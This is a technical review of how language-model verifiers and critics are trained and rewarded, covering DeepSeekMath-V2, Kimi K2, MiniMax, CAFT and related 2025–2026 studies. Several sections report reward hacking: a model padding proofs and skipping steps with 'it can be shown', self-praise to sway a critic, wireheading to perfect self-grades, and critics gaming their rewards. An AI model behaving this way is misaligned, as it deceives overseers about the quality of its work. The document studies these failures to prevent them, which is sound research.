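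The formula rewards the generator for identifying specific flaws, but not necessarily for expressing general doubt. Suppose a proof has a 40% chance of being perfect and otherwise deserves a score of 0. If the generator rates it perfect, the self-critique earns $0.24 \times 0.4 = 0.096$ on average. If the generator gives it 0, the self-critique earns something only when it names a real flaw. If the chance of that is 30%, the average is $0.24 \times 0.3 = 0.072$. The generator therefore earns more by rating the proof perfect, even though the proof is probably wrong.

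### Labeling new proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and experts needed more time to find them. But a better verifier required scores for these harder proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure in three steps:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the model writes $m$ meta-verifications. The critique counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
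3. The program looks at the critiques that gave the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof receives that score. If no critique found a valid flaw, the proof receives 1. In all other cases, the program discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

A hypothetical example shows why it helps to repeat both the critiques and the meta-verifications. Suppose a single critique has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error. With 64 independent critiques, the chance that at least one catches it is $1 - 0.9^{64}$, or 99.9%. But if each critique of a correct proof has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw, the chance of at least one false alarm in 64 critiques is about 96%. Suppose three meta-verifications then review each reported flaw, and each is right 90% of the time. A majority would approve an invented flaw only 2.8% of the time, and the chance that any invented flaw survives would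 fall to about 9%.

This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the verifier never notices a certain kind of error, it will miss that error in all 64 critiques, and the proof will enter the training data labeled as perfect. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but give no rate of agreement. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

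### Contest results and reuse

For the hardest contest problems, the researchers used a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. The program then took the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight critiques, preferably ones that reported flaws. The model wrote a new proof from each pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

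Experts graded the final proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.9% and Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7%, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

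The contest results also provide evidence about the verifier. For the problems that experts marked as fully solved, the model's proofs had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This evidence comes from people rather than the model's own grader, but it covers only 24 problems. The contest scores don't show how much meta-verification contributed, because the researchers didn't enter a version trained without it.

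DeepSeek reused the dataset and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2 in training Speciale, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). *Reasoning Cache* (2026) adapted DeepSeekMath-V2's search, having a model refine its best solutions using the critiques that had given them the lowest scores. By mid-2026, models could do mathematics beyond contest problems. *MaxProof*, a blog post by the AI developer MiniMax, mentions that GPT-5.5 had solved long-standing open problems.

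### Later tests of rewarding the reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reject a proof for the wrong reasons. Experts analyzed 888 model-written proofs of university-level statements, and eleven models judged the same proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to agree with the experts' analysis. The average drop across the models was 12.3 points. Some of the reasons that failed this test were incomplete rather than invented, but the result confirms that a correct verdict is weak evidence that the critique behind it is right.

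The same team ran a comparison that the DeepSeek paper lacks. They rewarded one verifier for its verdict alone and another for both its verdict and its reasons. The first rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs and the second 72.1%, while both accepted about 66% of correct ones. The test contained only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs. Unlike DeepSeek's, their meta-verifier compared each critique with an expert's analysis of the same proof, so it could penalize missed errors as well as invented ones. That may be why the verdicts improved here but not in DeepSeek's experiment.

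*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Its verifiers judge whether an image matches its description, and multiplying the rewards for the verdict and the explanation hardly improved their verdicts. The product is 0 whenever the verdict is wrong, however good the explanation is, so a weak verifier rarely learns anything about its explanations. The verdicts improved more when judging and explaining were separate tasks with separate rewards.

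MiniMax added the rewards instead of multiplying them. Its verifier earns

$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{error}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}}$,

where $R_{\text{error}}$ depends on whether the errors it names match those in a reference critique. A verifier that gives the right verdict for invented reasons could still collect 0.3, whereas DeepSeek's formula would give it nothing. On the other hand, a verifier that finds the right errors but misjudges their severity keeps most of its reward.

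### Pessimistic verification

DeepSeek's procedure checks whether a criticized error exists before lowering the proof's score. *Pessimistic verification* omits this check and rejects a proof if any of several independent reviews reports an error. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that this suits proofs because most reviews miss a subtle error. If only three of twelve reviews find it, a majority vote still accepts the proof. In their tests, adding reviews kept improving a verifier's performance under pessimistic verification but barely changed it under majority voting.

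Their most efficient version first has the model review the whole proof. If the model finds no errors, the program splits the proof in half and has the model concentrate on each half in turn, then on each quarter. Three rounds take at most $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ reviews, and an obvious error ends the process early. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini rejected 82% of the flawed solutions with this method, up from about 66% (calculated from the reported scores). It accepted 85% of the correct solutions, down from 92%.

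Some of these rejections were correct. Huang and colleagues examined solutions that a model had rejected but human graders considered correct. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 objections were to a critical error that the graders had overlooked, 9 were to minor errors, and 2 were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Pessimistic verification therefore works well only with a verifier that already has high precision. A weaker verifier needs something like meta-verification, but it may not do that reliably either.

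The researchers also used the method to guide Gemini 3 Pro as it revised its solutions to the 2025 IMO problems. The model scored 13 out of 42 without any checks, 17 with twelve repeated reviews of the whole proof, and 22 with the version that splits the proof. The splitting version used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated reviews. With only six problems, the differences are suggestive at best, and on one problem both kinds of checking lowered the score.

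Pessimism is easier to justify in training, where a generator can learn to exploit a lenient verifier. This happened with MiniMax's earlier model, M2, when a single judge scored its proofs against a rubric. Training scores appeared to improve, but the share of proofs that the judge rated highly and an independent scorer rated poorly rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs also nearly tripled in length, and the model learned to skip difficult steps with phrases such as "it can be shown".

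For its next model, M3, MiniMax had three differently configured verifiers score each proof and used the lowest score as the reward. It accepted that some sound proofs would go unrewarded because it considered rewarding wrong proofs the greater danger. Its own models were not yet good enough at checking proofs, so it used outside frontier models instead of adopting DeepSeek's combination of self-verification and meta-verification. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026), the paper on this system, reports 35 points out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the threshold for a human gold medal.

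*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for research-level mathematics, reviews the complete proof several times, then merges duplicate criticisms and keeps distinct ones. It rejects the proof if there is a single concrete, fatal defect, even if the reviews also contain many general statements that the proof looks correct.

### Dependence on experts and on checkable flaws

DeepSeekMath-V2 needed experts to score proofs and grade critiques before it could label proofs automatically. The automatic labels apply the experts' standards to harder proofs, but they can also repeat the verifier's mistakes. Kong and colleagues trained their verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. Because most of the annotated proofs were flawed, the verifier rejected proofs too readily, and the team had to add about 1,200 proofs that models had corrected using the experts' suggestions.

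Formal proof languages can reduce this dependence. Lean, for example, is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) counts a proof as correct if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the ordinary-language steps match it. The verifier is then rewarded for marking each step accurately as well as for its verdict, and it receives nothing if the verdict contradicts its marks. Experts no longer have to label the proofs, but the labels still depend on a model's judgment that the two versions match.

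Images allow a similar shortcut. Zhang and colleagues had their verifier draw a box around the faulty part of an image and rewarded it according to the overlap with a reference box. This reward trained the verifier about as well as one from a model that graded written explanations, and it left no grading model to fool. But the method still required reference boxes.

Even in mathematics, people can agree that a flaw exists but disagree about whether it matters. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. A meta-verifier that checked only whether the proof omitted a step would have approved many of these objections. DeepSeek's meta-verifier can do better only because the scoring rules separate minor omissions from fatal errors and experts have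 shown it how to apply them.

Outside mathematics, such rules are harder to write. A meta-verifier could confirm that the council summary leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, but whether a short summary should mention them depends on what its readers need. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends the use of one model as both author and judge to tasks that are hard to check. The model scores its own outputs against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek calls the scores highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations, but its account doesn't include a separate check of whether the judge's criticisms are true.

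## Kimi K2: a model scoring its own open-ended answers

Kimi K2 judged its own answers to hard-to-check tasks before DeepSeek-V4 did. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the model in July 2025. It has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), programs could check much of K2's work in mathematics and coding during reinforcement learning, but not its creative writing or its answers to open-ended questions. For the work that programs could not check, K2 compared its own answers with one another, and the comparisons supplied the reward. Moonshot calls this the self-critique rubric reward.

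### Ranking answers against rubrics

K2 first learned to judge during supervised fine-tuning, from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to the same prompt, then acts as the critic, comparing the answers in pairs and ranking them all. It applies three kinds of rubric:

- The core rubrics describe a good answer in general. It is brief but complete, and offers a single clear choice when the user asks for one. It reads as natural conversation and keeps to the substance of the request, without flattery or remarks about how odd the question is.
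- The prescriptive rubrics forbid two specific habits, complimenting the user at the start and explaining why the answer is good.
- Moonshot's data team writes further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2 keeps some freedom to weigh them against what the company calls the model's "internal priors", so the rubrics are only part of the standard K2 applies.

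Moonshot doesn't specify how a ranking becomes a number. One simple possibility is the share of comparisons that an answer wins. With four answers and a consistent critic, the rewards would be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with an average of 1/2. The training algorithm minimizes the average of

$\left( r - \bar{r} - \tau \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} \right)^2$,

where $r$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that prompt, and $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(y)$ are the probabilities of the answer before and after the update. The constant $\tau$ limits how far the model moves. The expression is zero when the log of the probability ratio equals $(r - \bar{r})/\tau$. If $\tau$ were 1, the update would aim to make the best of the four answers about 1.65 times as likely and the worst about 0.61 times as likely.

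A ranking can't penalize a flaw that all the answers share. If every draft of the council summary leaves out the cyclists, one draft still ranks first, and training makes it more likely. Moonshot also doesn't describe a check on the critic's reasons comparable to DeepSeek's meta-verification, so a flaw the critic invented could decide a ranking without being noticed.

### Rules against praise and self-justification

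Under the first prescriptive rubric, responses "must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question", such as "Good question!" The second prohibits "any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good" or how it fulfilled the request. Moonshot introduced these rules to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

Both habits are easy to produce and work on almost any prompt. A critic that scores for engagement may rate an answer slightly higher if it opens with a compliment, and reinforcement learning would then train the model to open every answer with one. Self-justification can influence the critic more directly. Suppose a user asks for a short poem about autumn, and the model writes one and adds that it "captures the melancholy of the season in vivid images". The added sentence doesn't improve the poem, but a critic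 may treat it as evidence of quality.

Moonshot guarded against similar tricks elsewhere in training. For tasks with detailed instructions, it added a check for answers that claim to have followed an instruction when they haven't. It also penalized answers that exceeded a length limit, which discourages padding. Each measure targets a known trick, so a new trick can work until someone notices it and adds a rule against it.

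Moonshot acknowledges that the rules prohibit disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate", even when the doubt is justified. Neither of the two published rules mentions disclaimers, so either the list is incomplete or the critic applies the ban on self-assessment more broadly than its wording suggests. The core rubrics also favor one decisive answer, so Moonshot warns that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty.

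This could matter often, because K2 answered only 31% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a deliberately hard test of factual knowledge. If K2 is uncertain about a date it gives, the accurate criticism is that the answer should state that uncertainty. Under these rubrics, however, an answer that did so could lose to one that sounded certain.

### Updating the critic on checkable tasks

K2 continues to learn as a critic during reinforcement learning. Moonshot updates the critic using the current model's latest answers to tasks whose results can be checked. It doesn't describe the training step in detail, but a natural version would show the critic a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and train it to prefer the right one. Using fresh answers trains the critic on the current model's mistakes, which change as the model improves.

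Moonshot expects the critic's better judgment to carry over to subjective tasks. This is plausible for some flaws. A critic that has learned to spot a faulty step in a physics problem may also spot one in an essay on why a bridge collapsed, since the essay contains calculations and causal claims. But a correct answer in algebra gives the critic no information about whether a poem is moving or a reply to a grieving user is too blunt. Correct answers also can't remove the preference for confident answers, which comes from the rubrics.

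The published evaluations cover the finished model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, where a language model judges the answers, K2 had a win rate of 85.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next best model in Moonshot's comparison, had 72.8%. On Moonshot's own test of Chinese user requests, K2 beat ChatGPT-4o in 65.4% of comparisons and lost in 17.0%. In July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes, K2 ranked fifth on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard based on blind votes from people.

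None of these evaluations isolates the effect of the self-critique reward. That would require training a second K2 without it, or one with a fixed critic, for comparison. Moonshot also doesn't report how often the critic agrees with people on open-ended answers. The Arena votes are the strongest evidence because they come from people, but voters may share the critic's preference for answers that sound confident.

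### Self-reward without criteria

K2's rubrics, preference data and checkable tasks all connect its judgments to something outside the model. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) tried self-reward with none of these. After each answer, the small model Qwen3.5-2B gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria.

Zhong trained the model on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, including questions about AI risk, introspection and moral dilemmas. The model wrote 16 answers to each. In 30 runs, Zhong told the model in the follow-up question that it was in training and could use "this chance to shape yourself". In another 30, Zhong asked only what reward the answer deserved. Training made highly rated answers more likely, but it did not directly teach the model to give higher ratings, because the rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number.

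All 60 runs began with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved differently. Some claimed humanlike feelings, others wrote about bliss or love of the universe, one sounded like a Party loyalist, and another produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. The original model had always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained ones gave various identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. One model learned the kind of self-justification that K2's second rule forbids, announcing "a complete and well-structured draft" that deserved "a full Band 10/10", although the scale ended at 9.

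The model's ratings were already generous before training. When Zhong asked it to grade its answers, only 71 of 248 responses contained a single number, and 42 of those numbers were 9. Ratings barely distinguish good answers from bad when most of them are at the top of the scale.

The training method may have magnified the remaining differences. Zhong used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If 15 answers get a 9 and one gets an 8, training discourages the lower-scoring answer as strongly as if it had received a 0. A chance preference for one phrase could therefore grow over 600 steps, and the favored phrase might differ between runs.

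Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. The claims of feelings are also hard to interpret. The untrained model always denied having feelings or being conscious. Many trained versions claimed to have feelings or be conscious, but many also answered "Yes" to almost any question, so Zhong also reported results without those versions. A larger model with ordinary tasks might drift less, because a 2-billion-parameter model is a weak judge and questions about its inner life have no reference answers.

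Self-reward can also fail on tasks with a clear goal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks. When the models' own grades set their reward, they learned to give themselves a perfect 10 while ignoring the task. This is wireheading, or manipulating the source of the reward instead of earning it. Separating the grade from the reward mostly solved the problem. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes a less obvious failure in reasoning problems, where a confidently wrong model may reward its own mistake and training then reinforces it.

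K2 can't inflate its grades this way because it ranks answers against each other, and they can't all come first. It can still make confident mistakes, though, and the updates from checkable tasks can correct a false belief only if one of those tasks exposes it.

### Three ways to reward a critic

Moonshot trains K2's critic to rank answers, and the critic's reward doesn't depend on whether its criticism would help improve them. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues trained critics to guide revisions of creative writing and research reports. The actor, which wrote and revised the text, and the critic both started as Qwen3-8B. The researchers compared rewarding the critic for the quality of the critique alone, for the improvement in the text, and for a joint assessment of the critique and the revision. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B,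 judged all three.

Each trained critic commented on the same first drafts so that the critics could be compared, and the original actor then revised the drafts using those comments. The first drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing test. The table shows how much the revisions improved on that score.

| Feedback given to the actor | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
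| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B as critic, without special training | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the quality of the critique | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for the improvement | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for both, judged together | 2.78 |

The first three rows show how a critic could game the improvement reward. The actor's score rises by about a point when it just tries again, so a critic that always advises adding detail and tightening the structure will often be followed by better revisions. During training, each draft receives four critiques and four revisions, and the critic learns from the differences in their rewards. But every critique whose revision beats the draft gets the same reward, even if the actor didn't use the critique.

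A critic can game the quality reward by writing impressive advice that the actor can't follow, because the judge never sees the revision. For example, a critique of a short story might ask for the narrator's unreliability to emerge gradually through contradictions between scenes. This may be excellent advice, but a small model might add a sentence saying the narrator is unreliable. The critique would still get full marks for being specific and important.

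An experiment with untrained critics supports this concern. When Kim and colleagues used a larger critic, the judge rated the critiques more highly, but on average the actor followed them only slightly better and the text improved only slightly more. When they gave the same critiques to a larger actor, both measures rose substantially. They did not document a trained critic exploiting either reward, so the evidence for gaming is indirect.

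The joint reward is meant to close both loopholes. The judge scores whether the critique is valid, whether the actor followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the request. Its overall score, from 1 to 10, becomes the reward. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored groups of four critiques for 200 prompts, it picked the same best critique as the original judge 89.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

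The researchers next used DPO to train the actor to prefer successful revisions over its drafts. Without critiques at test time, its WritingBench score rose to 75.18 with the critic rewarded for quality, 75.63 with the critic rewarded for improvement and 75.96 with the critic rewarded for both. The joint reward's lead over the improvement reward had halved, from 0.67 points to 0.33. One likely reason is that the training data included only revisions that a judge preferred to the draft, which would remove many of the failures caused by bad critiques.

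The two simpler rewards ranked in the opposite order on the creative portion of HelloBench, where the actor scored 45.14 with the improvement reward, 49.75 with the quality reward and 53.78 with the joint reward. The joint reward produced the highest score of the three on all six measures in the study, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated evaluations.

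Three rounds of alternating critic and actor training raised the WritingBench score further, to 76.72. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, three students preferred the resulting actor to the one from a single round by 36 to 5, with 8 ties. They also preferred the single-round actor to one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques, by 35 to 7. The students did not compare the three rewards, so the evidence that the joint reward beats the other two comes only from model judges.

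A critic also helps most when it has trained with the actor it will advise. For the Qwen3-8B actor, the gain after DPO was 2.29 points with a critic trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 2.75 with one trained with Qwen3-4B, and 3.63 with one trained with Qwen3-8B itself. However, a critic that is rewarded only when the actor can carry out its advice may learn to leave out serious problems that the actor can't fix, even though a human rater would still need to know about them.

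### Scoring critiques against key points

A critique can also end in a choice between two answers, with no revision to show whether the critique helped. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models that write such a critique before naming the better answer. If the reward depends only on the final choice, a random guess earns full reward half the time, whatever the critique contains. DeepSeek's verifier has a similar loophole, but guessing is easier here because there are only two possible verdicts.

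To close it, a second model lists the key points that a good critique of the two answers should cover. A third model then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, where "incorrect" means that the critique addressed the point but got it wrong. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the critique's score is

$q = \dfrac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$.

This is the F1 score for a precision of $m/(m+e)$ and a recall of $m/(m+u+e)$. Suppose there are five key points, and a critique gets three right, omits one and misstates one. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/5, and its score is 6/9, or about 0.67. An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one because it reduces both precision and recall.

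An assessment in the required format gets a reward of 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer and $1 + \lambda q$ if it chooses the right one, where $\lambda$ sets how much the critique matters. Li and colleagues chose this rule because rewarding good critiques that accompany a wrong choice could teach the model to write good reasons that don't determine its choice.

A model that keeps choosing the wrong answer would learn nothing from this reward, a problem that also arose with OmniVerifier-M1. So when every assessment in a group chooses the wrong answer, the program picks one assessment and prompts the model to try again. The prompt includes the key points and how the critique fell short of them, but not the fact that the choice was wrong. If the new assessment chooses correctly, it replaces the old one in the training data.

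The training data includes 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, which a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, converted into key points. Another 48,000 comparisons record only which answer was better. For these, the second model writes its own key points and is rewarded when critiques that reached the right verdict score higher on them. This could favor points that predict the verdict over points that people would have considered important, so Li and colleagues also keep training the second model on the human critiques.

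The tests used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both scored higher on all seven benchmarks than models rewarded only for their verdicts and than earlier methods that used human critiques. The benchmarks test which answer a model prefers, so they provide only indirect evidence that the critiques became more accurate.

The scoring formula also doesn't penalize invented flaws outside the listed key points, because it measures precision only on those points. If the critique in the example also named two nonexistent flaws unrelated to the five points, its score would still be 0.67, even though only three of its six claims would be right. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has the opposite gap, because it doesn't penalize missed flaws.

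## Agents and reasoning models trained on the text of critiques

Constitutional AI fine-tuned its model on revisions without the critiques. Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT, October 2026), a method Zeng and colleagues developed for agents, trains on the critiques as well. An agent can break a company's rules, call a tool incorrectly or act before it has the information it needs. A corrected action shows what the agent should have done, but not which of these mistakes it made.

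### How CAFT builds its training data

The model being trained (the student) attempts each training task 16 times. An expert model then reviews every step. If a step is wrong, the expert writes one sentence about the mistake, followed by the action the student should have taken. The expert has information the student lacks, including the correct reference actions or target product and, in customer-service tasks, the grading criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions.

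Suppose an airline agent charges a customer for a new flight without asking for confirmation. The critique might read, "I changed the flight before the customer had agreed to the charge", and the corrected action would be a message asking the customer to agree. The expert writes in the first person so that the student can learn the text as its own. The student also trains on its own correct steps, at a tenth of the weight. After training, the student works without the expert and writes no critiques, so any gain must come from a change in how it acts.

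The expert is instructed not to invent flaws. In customer-service tasks, it must accept a step when in doubt and object only to errors that affect the outcome. It also labels each step as critical or not, which the researchers found important for keeping it from marking every step wrong. In shopping tasks, it must not mention the target product, because the student could not have known it. It can object that the student left the requested color out of a search, because the student could see the request.

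### Explanations compared with corrections

Zeng and colleagues used customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench and shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated store where the agent must buy an item that meets every condition in a request. The expert was always Gemma 4 31B. Three of the four students were smaller models, and the fourth was Gemma 4 31B itself, so in that case the model criticized its own runs.

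The researchers kept the runs and the expert's comments the same and varied only what the student learned from its wrong steps. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the eight combinations of student and test.

| Student and test | Untrained | Correction only, mistake removed | Correction only, mistake shown | Critique only | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, service | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
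| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, shopping | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, service | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, shopping | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |

Training on critiques and corrections beat ordinary training on corrections, with the mistake removed, in all eight combinations, by an average of 8.4 points. With the mistake shown, training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone in all eight, by an average of 5.0 points. Without the Nemotron shopping result, these averages would fall to 5.6 and 3.1 points.

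When Gemma 4 31B criticized its own runs, it improved by 4.3 points on customer service and 7.9 on shopping. Most of the shopping gain also appeared with corrections alone. The critiques added only 2.7 points on customer service and 1.4 on shopping, and differences this small could be due to chance because the tests had just 60 service tasks and 100 shopping requests. After a second round of criticism and training, the model's score rose slightly on shopping but fell back to 65.4% on customer service, almost where it had started.

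To find out how much the privileged information matters, the researchers withheld it from the expert and retrained the three smaller students on the customer-service tasks. The students' success rates were 7.5 points lower on average than when the expert had the information. The students still did better than before training, but their critic was a much larger model. The researchers did not repeat this test with Gemma 4 31B as its own critic, so they have no result for a model that learns from its own critiques without privileged information.

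### Why explaining an error might improve later actions

A critique can state the rule that a mistake broke. If an agent cancels an order that has already shipped, the corrected action mostly contains details of that order, but the critique "I cancelled the order without checking that it was still pending" gives a condition that applies to every cancellation. It also suggests the right action, so a student trained only on critiques still learns something about corrections.

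In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied what a critique adds when a model reads it. They used on-policy self-distillation, in which a model writes a solution and a copy of the model, the teacher, reads that solution with extra information in its context. At each token, the teacher computes a probability for each possible next token, and training moves the original model's probabilities toward the teacher's.

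Giving the teacher the correct solution changed its probabilities little more at the student's errors than elsewhere. A critique by GPT-5.2 clearly changed them at the errors and made the teacher less likely to continue as the student had. The researchers subtracted the effect of a critique of an unrelated solution, so the result was not just a response to critical-sounding text. Each critique quoted the faulty sentence and explained why it was wrong. The quote mainly affected where the teacher's probabilities changed, while the explanation did more to shift them away from the student's words. On logic puzzles, that shift shrank by about three quarters when the critique contained only the quote.

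*The Role of Feedback Alignment* and related work also favor comments that follow the student's own steps. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), Kara and Ersoy found that a teacher given such a critique raised accuracy by 5.27 points more than a teacher given the reference solution. These studies examine the effect of reading a critique, but CAFT trains the student to write one, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

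A simpler explanation is that critiques give the student more text to learn from. CAFT had no comparison with equally long but irrelevant explanations, but the earlier *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) did control for length. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPT-4o's critiques of 50,000 solutions, and the model averaged 57.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for a model trained on GPT-4o's own solutions. Critiques limited to about the length of ordinary solutions still gave 55.2%, so length explains little of the difference.

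However, about 20% of the 50 critiques inspected contained inaccuracies, such as a missed error or an objection to a correct step. A model can therefore improve by training on critiques even when some of them are inaccurate, so better task scores are weak evidence that the critiques were accurate.

Training on critiques alone can also harm ordinary performance. When Zeng and colleagues left out the student's correct steps, Nemotron's success on customer service fell from 60.3% to 53.2%. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to programming, mixing in tasks that rewarded correct critiques raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 2.4 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, but training only on critique tasks did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang, Yue and Chen, by contrast, found that adding 50,000 ordinary solutions to the training data lowered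 their model's average from 57.1% to 54.8%. Their result might differ because they began with a pretrained model or because they took the solutions from another dataset.

Another test of CAFT suggests that students mainly learn to avoid the errors their critic can detect. The expert reviewed the agents' actions as they worked and replaced any it judged wrong. It corrected Nemotron 2.7 times per shopping task after training, down from 6.0 before. But with these corrections, the three trained shopping agents succeeded only 68% to 75% of the time, compared with 80% to 81% for the untrained agents. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the errors the expert missed had become more damaging.

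### Filtering critiques from a weaker model

Jin, Li and colleagues (June 2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a small model criticize a larger one. They argue that the critic doesn't have to solve the problem, because a general hint such as "a condition is missing" may be enough for the stronger model to find the error. But a weak critic also writes many poor critiques, so they keep a critique only if

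$h = r_{\text{outcome}} \times r_{\text{rubric}} = 1$.

The first term is 1 if the strong model's revised answer is correct, and the second is 1 if the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.

In an invented example, a shop takes 25% off an 80-dollar coat, then another 10% off the reduced price. The correct final price is 54 dollars, but the model adds the discounts together and answers 52.

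| Critique | Revised answer | Outcome check | Rubric check | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check which price the second discount applies to." | 54 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "This answer could be improved." | 54 | 1 | 0 | No |
| "Check which price the second discount applies to." | 52 | 0 | 1 | No |
| "The answer should be rounded up to 60." | 60 | 0 | 0 | No |

The second critique passes the outcome check because the model recalculates and happens to notice its mistake. It fails the rubric check because it could apply to any answer and gives no direction. In the third row, the filter discards a good critique because the model didn't act on it.

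The outcome check can also pass a critique of an answer that was already correct. If the model ignores the critic's false objection, the revised answer is still correct, and only the rubric check can remove the objection. Jin and colleagues did not train a version without the rubric check, so its contribution is unknown. The outcome check requires a way to tell whether an answer is correct, although the method is meant for tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge.

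The strong model trains by self-distillation from a teacher that has one of these critiques in its context, so it learns to answer as if it had already read a critique, but not to write one. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Phi-4-14B's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a high of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, Qwen3-4B's rose from 38.2% to 42.7% partway through training but ended at 39.3%.

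The experiments before training raise doubts about how much the critiques themselves contributed. With 16 attempts at each IFEval task, Phi-4-14B on its own succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks, compared with 90.8% when it revised after the small model's critiques. The rate was still 88.0% when the researchers reused, where available, critiques that had earlier turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Much of the gain may therefore come from revising at all, but the researchers did not test revision without critiques.

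### Self-critique followed by reinforcement learning

In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (January 2026), Wang, Song and colleagues had the student write all the critiques itself, without seeing the correct answer. The student solved a mathematics problem, then judged its solution and corrected it if necessary. The researchers checked the result against the known answer, kept only the critiques that reached the right conclusion, and fine-tuned the student to write them.

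In one training example, the student had to find the area of a triangle from the area of a neighboring one. It multiplied 20 by 4/5 and got 16, when it should have divided to get 25. In the critique, it solved the problem again, noticed that the answers disagreed, and found that it had inverted the ratio. Training on such a critique also trains the model on a correct solution.

The researchers therefore compared this method with fine-tuning on the same number of the model's own correct solutions. The average score on four tests of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 58.5% to 61.7% with critiques and to 59.1% with solutions. A 14-billion-parameter model's average rose from 68.1% to 69.8% with critiques and to 68.6% with solutions. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models hardly improved. The best mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model had 1,000 critiques that corrected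 a wrong answer and 500 that confirmed a right one, but other mixtures scored within 1.5 points of it.

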